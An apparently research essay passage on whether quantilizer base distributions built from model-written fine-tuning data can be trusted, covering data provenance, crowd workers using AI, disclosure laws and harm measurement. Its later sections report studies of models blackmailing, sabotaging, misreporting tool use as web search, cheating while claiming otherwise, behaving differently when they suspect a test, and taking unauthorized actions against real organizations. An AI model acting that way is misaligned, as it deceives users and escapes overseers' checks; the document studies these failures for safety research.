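Selection by a score isn't unique to synthetic data. The Stack Exchange answers in LIMA's training set were all top-voted, and Carey kept the highest-scoring games before he trained his networks. Meta included a small amount of human-curated material in Llama 3's fine-tuning data and filtered the data for quality, keeping examples that scored in the top quarter on a reward model or got full marks from a Llama model.

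Keeping the top quarter of a set of demonstrations and imitating it exactly is the same as quantilizing with *q* = 0.25. If a developer then applies a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, the combined factor is 40, as if *q* had been 0.025 from the start. This is far below 10,000 because the developer filters the human text only once, while each round of repeated rejection sampling produces new responses from a model that has already shifted toward high scores.

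## What do present-day checkpoints rest on, and can anyone check?

Other models now write nearly all of the demonstrations used to fine-tune the open models whose data is best documented. People still write many of the prompts, choose the teacher models and set the rules for discarding responses. For the leading closed models, outsiders can't tell how much of the fine-tuning data people wrote.

### How models took over the writing

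In 2022, OpenAI's labelers wrote about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT. Later that year, *Self-Instruct* started from 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more tasks and their answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used the same 175 tasks to get 52,000 demonstrations from a newer OpenAI model for less than $500. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on these demonstrations to make Alpaca.

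By 2024, NVIDIA, a large chip maker, was doing the same for its main models. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the data for the model's supervised and preference fine-tuning was synthetic. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for comparing responses. NVIDIA said it did this because collecting good data from people is slow and expensive.

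The 10,000 human-annotated examples for supervised fine-tuning are nearly as many as in InstructGPT's whole set, so the human contribution shrank mainly as a share of the total, but that share matters for a base distribution. Suppose people wrote 2% of a model's demonstrations, a teacher model wrote the rest, and the trained model copies this mixture exactly. If people do some harm once in a million responses and the teacher does it once in a thousand, the trained model does it 0.098% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could do it up to 9.8% of the time. Both rates would be almost the same if the people never did the harm.

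*Olmo 3* breaks down the training data for two kinds of model released in 2025. The smaller Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, trained on 2.27 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated responses for math, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 generated them for chat and safety prompts. Other responses came from existing synthetic datasets.

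Olmo 3's Instruct model, which answers directly, was trained on 2.15 million examples. Its developers replaced responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Their table lists where each group of prompts came from, but not who wrote the responses, so the human share has to be estimated. Three of the collections, Aya, FLAN and OpenAssistant, drew heavily on human work when researchers first compiled them. Even if people wrote every response taken from these three, those responses would make up about 9% of the Instruct set.

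For some coding prompts, the Olmo 3 team generated up to 16 responses with QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests. Unlike InstructGPT's data, this gives a quantilizer several options for the same prompt. But the options only show how one model's answers vary, so a developer can't use them to find out what 16 programmers would have done.

NVIDIA's reports *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) name the teachers for each kind of task.

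| Task | Who wrote the responses for Nemotron 3 Ultra | Who wrote them for Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Kimi K3 |
| Mathematical proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.2 |
| Chat | GLM-5 | Recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, added to older data |

Nemotron 3 Ultra's math and competitive programming sets alone contained about 7.2 million responses, more than 500 times as many as InstructGPT's labelers wrote.

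Even this unusually full record is hard to follow. The October report names DeepSeek V4 Pro as the main reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, while the math section of the June report names the two V3.2 models. The reports may describe different versions or parts of the data. An outsider would have to find out which model was the teacher before examining it.

### What people still contribute

In a chat example for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the opening prompt might be the only part that a person wrote. A real user had typed it into a public chatbot. GLM-5 wrote several replies, and a reward model picked the best. GLM-5 then wrote the user's later messages too, following strategies that NVIDIA's staff had written, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption.

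People also shape the data through rules. NVIDIA assigned a policy to each safety prompt, and a model wrote responses to fit it. For software repairs, NVIDIA wanted to exclude attempts that completed the task but would teach bad habits, so an automatic filter removed those in which the model used forbidden version-control commands, left debugging statements in its code or edited a program without ever running the tests. These rules have the same limitation as a written score. They cover only what the developers thought to forbid, so a bad habit that nobody anticipated will pass the filter.

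NVIDIA also worked with data vendors to collect research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Two models then did the searching and wrote the answers. A vendor's careful vetting of its workers would therefore be evidence about who wrote the questions, but not about who wrote the answers, which are what the quantilizer selects from.

In some cases people wrote the answer and a model wrote the question. In the hardware-design data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the correct answers derive from designs in open-source repositories, and models wrote the specifications that those designs satisfy. These examples are closer to real human work than most of the data, although the designers were unvetted and weren't responding to these specifications.

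*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) mixed human and machine authorship more thoroughly. The researchers converted about 18 million real questions and requests into templates with blanks. Software matched each template to a web document that could answer it, and a small model filled in the blanks and copied out a relevant passage. At least 80% of each answer had to come word for word from the document. This produced over a billion instruction-answer pairs, which the researchers described as primarily human-written.

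That is accurate by word count, but a demonstration is evidence of how a person responds to a situation, and the document's author never saw the question. Suppose a toxicologist describes lethal doses in a handbook for emergency doctors, and the software matches the passage to a question from an anonymous stranger. The toxicologist might have refused to answer that person. The toxicologist wrote the passage, but the software and the model selected it as an answer.

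### When there is no human starting point

Going back to the pretrained model may not avoid these complications, because a developer can no longer safely assume that it learned only from text that people wrote. Before supervised fine-tuning began, Olmo 3 had trained on reasoning that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote for the purpose. For a trillion tokens of its pretraining, Nemotron 3.5 Super learned to match the probabilities of a larger NVIDIA model.

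NVIDIA also had models translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens, though Nemotron 3.5 Super trained on only a small part of them. For twelve of the languages, Google's Gemma 4 both translated the documents and judged the translations. NVIDIA acknowledged that the model might favor its own translations. People checked only samples. A person wrote the English original of a Hindi text in this collection, but a model chose the Hindi wording, and perhaps no one has read it.

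*It's All Training* (2026) goes further. It used models to generate almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, then trained small models on nothing else. There was no separate stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so these models have no SFT checkpoint in the usual sense, and their demonstrations can't be separated from the rest of their training data.

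The project also shows how much of a model's conduct its developers can decide in advance. They designed 20% of the main question set to call for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer. Without these questions, the models would have learned that every question has a confident reply. The precaution is sensible, but the 20% is a setting in a data generator, so it doesn't show how often knowledgeable people admit that they don't know something.

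### Choosing a teacher

When models write the demonstrations, developers choose a teacher model instead of hiring people. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen observed in *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) that developers often take the largest model available without systematically comparing teachers. They tested ten teachers in six languages and trained 240 student models on the outputs. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, behind several much smaller models, and Gemma 3 27B came first.

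Miranda and colleagues scored each teacher on the variety and fluency of its text and on its students' performance in chat, math and cultural knowledge. These are good criteria for choosing a teacher, but none of them concerns honesty or restraint. They also suggest using a teacher from the same family as the student when the quality of the available teachers is unknown. That could increase the risk of subliminal learning, which is strongest when the two models share starting weights.

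NVIDIA also compared two of the teacher models it used on performance. Nemotron 3 Ultra's reasoning scores largely stopped improving after one pass through DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses. With Kimi K3 as the teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super, scores kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA suspected that a smaller model needs more exposure to absorb Kimi K3's more concise reasoning.

Developers remove some of the traits they can see. The Olmo 3 team discarded responses that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. The need for this filter confirms that teacher models' answers contain other traits besides skill.

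Model-written data also pass from one developer to another. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on a public NVIDIA dataset that Qwen and DeepSeek models helped write. According to the dataset's license, anyone who distributes a model trained on the data must follow the terms set by Qwen and DeepSeek. EngGPT2's developers therefore have a legal reason to keep track of which models wrote their data, but no similar legal reason to know who wrote the demonstrations used to train Qwen or DeepSeek.

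### Paid writers who use language models

People paid to write demonstrations may use a language model to write them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and ran a classifier on the summaries, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

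A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that the rate of model use was about 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The model-written summaries were good but resembled each other. However, when the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information, so a developer who enforces human authorship may have to accept worse writing.

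Newer evidence suggests that the rate depends heavily on where a developer recruits. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared Mechanical Turk with Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. All participants were in the United States, had approval rates above 98%, and took the same five-minute survey.

| | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 49 |
| Flagged as using a language model | 8% | 83.7% |
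| Connected from closely related internet addresses | 0% | 40.8% |

The 8% on Prolific was four people out of 50, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The gap between the platforms is still much too large to be chance. The related addresses also suggest that some Mechanical Turk accounts belonged to coordinated groups. If so, a developer who paid 49 accounts there might have hired considerably fewer people.

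Expert demonstrations differ from surveys and summaries, and high pay and monitoring software may deter expert contractors from pasting in an AI-generated answer. But lawyers and doctors also have easy access to good models, and approval ratings evidently didn't prevent AI use on Mechanical Turk. A platform's assurance that its workers are human is therefore weak evidence that they wrote their answers without AI.

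If 8% of a model's responses imitate undeclared AI writing, and all of these get top scores because they are polished, then by the *w*/*q* formula a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses one of them 80% of the time. The developer would believe that the base came from vetted people, when most of the selected actions imitated an AI nobody had examined. AI-written responses also resemble each other, so the quantilizer has fewer distinct options than the number of workers would suggest.

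### How much of the new web is AI-written?

Estimates of how much web text is AI-generated depend on what counts as AI-generated. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated that about half of newly published articles were mainly AI-generated. The search company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written.

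Most of the pages in the Ahrefs study mixed human and AI text. A person may have written an article and had a model correct the grammar, in which case the judgment in the text is still the person's. If the person outlined the article and a model drafted it, the judgment may not be theirs. This difference matters to anyone who wants to collect human demonstrations, but the finished pages can look the same.

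Both estimates also depend on automatic detectors, which make mistakes, and people aren't a reliable alternative. *When Detection Fails* (2025) cites earlier studies in which human readers could no longer reliably tell AI-written text from human writing. Its own experiments use models fine-tuned to imitate social media posts, whose output the researchers expected to be harder to detect than that of ordinary chatbots. A labeler who wants to hide AI use could do something similar by giving a model samples of their own writing.

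Even a fairly good detector can't make a badly contaminated set of demonstrations usable. Suppose a developer buys 13,000 demonstrations and discards everything flagged by a detector that catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human writing.

| AI-written share before filtering | Demonstrations kept | AI-written share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as on Prolific | About 11,500 | 0.9% |
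| 84%, as on Mechanical Turk | About 3,100 | 36% |

In the better case, the remaining 0.9% could still make up about 90% of what a quantilizer selects at *q* = 0.01, if the trained model reproduced the AI-written responses at the same rate and they all had top scores. As with a safety filter, running the same detector again would probably remove few of the responses it missed the first time.

Recording how a text was written is more promising than judging the finished text. Veselovsky and colleagues used keystrokes because a 150-word summary that appears in a single paste is suspicious whatever its style. A developer can require such records from paid labelers but can't obtain them for a web page published last year.

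### What the makers of closed models disclose

The largest developers publish much less about their demonstrations than NVIDIA or the Olmo 3 team do. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists public web data, private data from third parties, work by labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 lists public data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

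These lists show that the companies use several kinds of source, but leave out the number of demonstrations, the share that people wrote, the teacher models that generated the synthetic data and the instructions that the contractors followed. A reader can't tell whether contractors wrote most of the responses used in supervised fine-tuning or only graded responses from models.

News reports of lawyers and other professionals writing ideal answers for AI companies don't settle who wrote most of the demonstrations. Tens of thousands of contractors could produce a lot of text, but a single automated data pipeline can produce millions of responses. The companies may also spend their expert budget on grading criteria and difficult test questions, which would affect the proxy score more than the base distribution.

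Laboratories have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy. A good fine-tuning set is expensive, and a detailed description would help competitors copy it. *It's All Training* observes that many leading laboratories have built synthetic datasets with their best models and that none of these datasets are public.

### What disclosure law requires

Two laws now require developers to publish information about training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning.

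The template has a separate section on synthetic data, where a provider must state whether it generated training data with AI or had someone else do so, and in what form, such as text or images. The provider must also identify the models that produced the data, and describe its own unreleased ones in general terms. This helps trace a chain of teachers. But a provider that trained on another company's public synthetic dataset could list it among public datasets, where its origin would be less obvious.

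California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to provide a high-level summary of the datasets behind them. The summary must cover a dozen points, such as the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data and may explain why they needed it, but they don't have to name the models that generated it. Days before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that the law would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

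Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to protect copyright, privacy and consumers, and the rules are poorly suited to checking the human-imitation argument. The table compares what an outsider would learn from complete and honest answers under each law with what the Olmo 3 team has published voluntarily.

| What an outsider needs to know | EU template | AB 2013 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did models write any of the data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
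| Which models? | Largely | No | Largely |
| What share of the demonstrations did people write? | No | No | Only a rough estimate |
| How did the developer choose and instruct those people? | No | No | No |
| What do the demonstrations contain? | Only in general terms | Only in general terms | Yes, in full |

A developer with 99% human-written demonstrations and one with 1% could both truthfully say they used synthetic data. The human-imitation argument might be reasonable for the first and hopeless for the second. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to ask what share of responses people wrote at each stage of fine-tuning, along with the names of any teacher models and the instructions given to labelers. A developer could provide all this without releasing a single demonstration.

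### Checking from outside

The best-known independent attempt to trace the origins of public datasets is the Data Provenance Initiative, which audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It recorded who made each dataset, from what sources and under which license. Popular hosting sites listed no license for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licenses they did list were wrong.

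Licenses are among the easiest facts to record about a dataset, so these error rates are discouraging for anyone who needs to know how carefully its authors worked. An audit like this can establish whether GPT-4 or volunteers wrote a set of answers, but it can't recover facts the makers never recorded, such as whether a volunteer was using ChatGPT. It also covers only released datasets.

More training datasets are available than a few years ago. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA released most of that model's training data along with its code for supervised fine-tuning. Such data allows an outsider to run checks that are impossible with only a summary, such as counting the responses from each teacher, searching for a particular harm or retraining a model without a suspicious group of examples.

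If a model's data are secret but its weights are public, an outsider could try to extract the demonstrations from the model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) tests this on OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it generate both a question and an answer. They could compare the results with the real data because the developers had published all 939,000 fine-tuning examples.

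Extracted text could show what kinds of demonstration a developer used, and it might include phrases typical of a particular teacher. It wouldn't identify a human author or show what instructions that person followed. The method also requires control over the exact input to the model, and companies that offer a model only through a chat service usually don't allow that.

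## Can a base be trusted for reasons other than human authorship?

If outsiders can't find out who wrote a model's demonstrations, a developer needs another way to justify trust in the model. The 1/*q* bound allows this because human authorship is only one kind of evidence that a base's expected hidden cost is low. A developer could also have a model write demonstrations that follow stated principles, or measure how often the trained checkpoint does harm.

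### Writing demonstrations from principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbor's wifi.
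2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticize its answer in light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm.
4. The second and third steps repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

They did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. Crowd workers judged the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. A second stage improved on both. In it, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, and its choices became the reward for reinforcement learning. The workers had instructions to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, which probably counted against the model trained on human labels.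 For a quantilizer, the natural base is the fine-tuned model from the first stage, which had the weaker result.

Best-of-*n* makes a response at most *n* times as likely as before, but rewriting has no such limit, because a model can turn an answer into one that it would almost never have given at first. The developer therefore can't calculate the harm rate after the revisions from the rate before them and has to measure it.

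### Teaching the reasons as well as the actions

Anthropic now trains its Claude models on a much longer constitution. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several kinds of training data written from it. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The most efficient data came from conversations in which a user, and not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma. The researchers produced them in six steps:

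1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the draft.
5. Generate a first response under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrite the response to fit it.

The table gives the average rate of misconduct across the three tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

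| Additional training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, written under instructions that drew out the model's values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 6 | 19% |
| Advice to users, all six steps | About 1% |

Every example behind the 15% figure showed the right action. Most of the difference came from adding an explanation of why the action was right. The advice set was also about 28 times smaller than the larger temptation set.

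Even a 1% rate of misconduct is high for a quantilizer's base distribution. In these tests, misconduct helps the model reach its goal, so a proxy score that measures progress toward the goal would rank it near the top. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then choose misconduct every time. Ordinary work seldom contains such strong temptations, but the bound gives no protection when they arise.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn against training on examples that resemble the test. Doing so lowered the measured misconduct without improving behavior in a broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

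Another method trains on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, with no demonstrations. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. Tice and colleagues found that similar synthetic documents changed a pretrained model more when they came late in its training. But the good behavior may depend on the character the model plays. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a developer who renames the agent could be using a less safe base.

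### The principles, the model or the checkers?

Bai and colleagues describe their 16 principles as ad hoc, and they found that using more of them did not significantly affect harmlessness scores. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". It doesn't define those words, so the model must rely on an idea of good people that it learned mostly from human text. Human conduct still influences the demonstrations, but only through the model's interpretation of it.

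The model's contribution is large. Its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful. Larger models did nearly as well when they revised without criticizing first. In the later experiment, the rewriting in step 6 accounted for almost all of the improvement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) concludes that the method combines the designers' judgment, expressed through the principles they choose, with whatever the model draws on to apply them. Unlike the help-seeking imitator, the model doesn't request human help when it is unclear what a principle requires.

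According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, researchers often describe human feedback as noisy but only slightly biased, and AI feedback as biased but only slightly noisy. A model that misinterprets a principle will repeat the same mistake in thousands of demonstrations, whereas forty labelers would probably make different mistakes. This matters because a quantilizer is more vulnerable to one common mistake than to many rare ones.

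People could check the demonstrations, but models now do much of the checking too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 5 generated, rewrote and scored them, so any blind spot it has would affect all three steps. The researchers chose it because Anthropic considered it the company's most aligned model at the time.

Human checkers have a different problem, because they can judge every action correctly and still miss how training on those actions will change a model. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained models on synthetic records of agents at work. Records with hostile acts, such as shutting down another agent's process, raised the rate at which models leaked confidential information from 4.6% to 24.9%. Comparable records that were harmless from the start still raised it to 15.5%, and slightly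 more when Gemini 2.5 Flash had written them than when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. Subliminal learning is a further concern when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it share starting weights, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for training Claude Sonnet 4.

The strongest reason to trust the model that writes the demonstrations is how it behaves in tests. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the writer because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. The case for data written from principles therefore depends on testing both the writer and the model trained on its demonstrations.

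### Three million clean samples

Measurement could in principle replace provenance altogether. Suppose a developer wants a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 to do some harm H at most 0.01% of the time. Since Q(H) ≤ D(H)/*q*, it is enough that

D(H) ≤ 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/0.000001, or 3 million, independent samples without the harm.

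| *q* | Highest acceptable rate in the base | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If one sample is harmful, the developer needs about 4.7 million samples in total to support the same claim. The samples must also come from the situations the agent will face. If only one in 1,000 involves access to a payroll, three million samples include 3,000 that do, so the limit on the rate of harm in payroll work is 0.1% in the base and 10% after selection.

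Generating three million responses is feasible, but judging them is harder. A developer could instead draw 100 responses to each of 30,000 prompts and judge only the highest-scoring one. Thirty thousand clean results would show that best-of-100, which is similar to this quantilizer, does the harm less than 0.01% of the time. That result would hold only for the score used in the test, but three million clean samples from the base would establish a limit on the harm under any score. This is useful because designers often have to revise a score after finding a flaw in it.

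### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) comes closest to such a measurement. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had a new model write a replacement. Other models then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The predicted rate of a misbehavior was typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release.

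OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. That rate is five times the one-in-a-million target, so a harm just below it could reach 0.05% after selection at *q* = 0.01. For kinds of misbehavior nobody has seen before, the study's threshold was about 0.003%, or 0.3% after selection.

The predictions also contain some large errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4 occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. A developer who relied on the prediction would have calculated that the rate after selection could be at most 0.17%, when the correct limit was 3.5%. The paper attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could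 reduce.

Most of the study replayed single chat responses. For agents, the researchers used 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees, and a model simulated the files and websites the agent would use. Even if 120,000 such records contained no instance of some harm, the upper limit on its rate would still be 0.0025% in the base and 0.25% after selection.

### Harms that testers do not recognize

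A sample counts as clean when a grader finds nothing wrong with it. If graders miss half of the harmful samples, the developer needs six million clean samples instead of three million. If graders can't recognize the harm at all, no number of clean samples is enough.

Auditors can catch some harms that nobody has listed, even odd ones like calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this to the user as a web search. OpenAI's automated audit would have found it before release. Other unlisted harms are easy to misread. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating, and at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use numbers that differed from those in its code.

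Searching more records helps only if the search covers the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test records that found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems. That scan missed a set of records containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no further case as serious. The larger scan began with signs of internet access, because by then the investigators knew what to look for.

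Progress on one test can also leave other kinds of misconduct unchanged. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have stopped blackmailing people in tests. In other simulations, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

### Models that suspect a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has reason to doubt this. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers track a model are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. The same article says models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning,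 so a model's suspicions may not always appear in the text that testers read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of these changes were happening faster than AISI had anticipated.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. In the worst case, it would behave well whenever it considered this. If it considered this in 96% of three million clean samples, only the other 120,000 would be evidence about real use, and the limit after selection would rise from 0.01% to 0.25%.

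Measurements of the actual effect point in different directions:

- In Anthropic's original blackmail study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.
- peralice added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the environment measured its behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative.
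- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even lead it to cause harm. During an AISI security exercise in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the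 model believed nothing was real.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, up from 32–36% in earlier models. Anthropic published little about how those choices changed, so a reader can't correct the test results for it.

Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of the examples in traditional tests. But developers can replay only what users have already asked for, so they still have to invent tests for a new kind of job or a new level of access. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns finished models, and an SFT checkpoint may classify conversations as tests more or less often.

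### The record of human conduct

People also behave better when they know someone is watching, but much of the human record comes from occasions when nobody was running a test. The record also covers harms that no researcher listed in advance, because harm usually has a victim. A patient who gets the wrong drug may complain, and an auditor may notice missing money years later. In a simulated test, the patient and the money don't exist, so a harm that the graders miss goes unreported.

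A widely used model also builds up a record of complaints. But each new checkpoint is a different model, and its predecessor's record applies only to the extent that the two behave alike. Pharmacists also change from one generation to the next, though probably much more slowly.

Even with the human record, the developer still has to measure the imitation gap to show that it is small. For rare harms, this takes about as many samples as testing the model directly. Human authorship adds a reason to expect that harms nobody tested for are also rare, provided the model copies people closely.

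### Could a well-tested model be safer than a person?

Someone who trusts testing more can object that this standard is unfair to models. Testers can put a model through three million trials, or repeat the same temptation a thousand times with its memory erased, which an employer can't do with an applicant. A model also doesn't get tired or need money, and its principles can be stricter than those most people live up to. If tests show that a model does some harm once in a million times and the average person does it once in 100,000, the model is the better base for that harm, whoever wrote its demonstrations.

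This argument is sound for harms that testers can define, recognize and provoke. But a 1% misconduct rate in a fictional dilemma isn't evidence that a model behaves better than people unless testers give people the same dilemma.

The disagreement is mostly about harms that the tests don't cover. Suppose that people do the tested harms ten times per million actions and the untested ones once per million, while the model does the tested harms once per million. The model is safer overall as long as it does untested harms fewer than ten times per million. Victims and auditors provide some evidence of how often people do untested harms. The only support for a low rate in the model is the assumption that good behavior in tests extends to situations unlike them, and Sonnet 4.5's record shows that it sometimes doesn't.

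The average person is also a low standard. A developer who relies on human imitation can choose pharmacists with a clean record and pool demonstrations from people whose weaknesses differ. Copies of one checkpoint share weaknesses, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.
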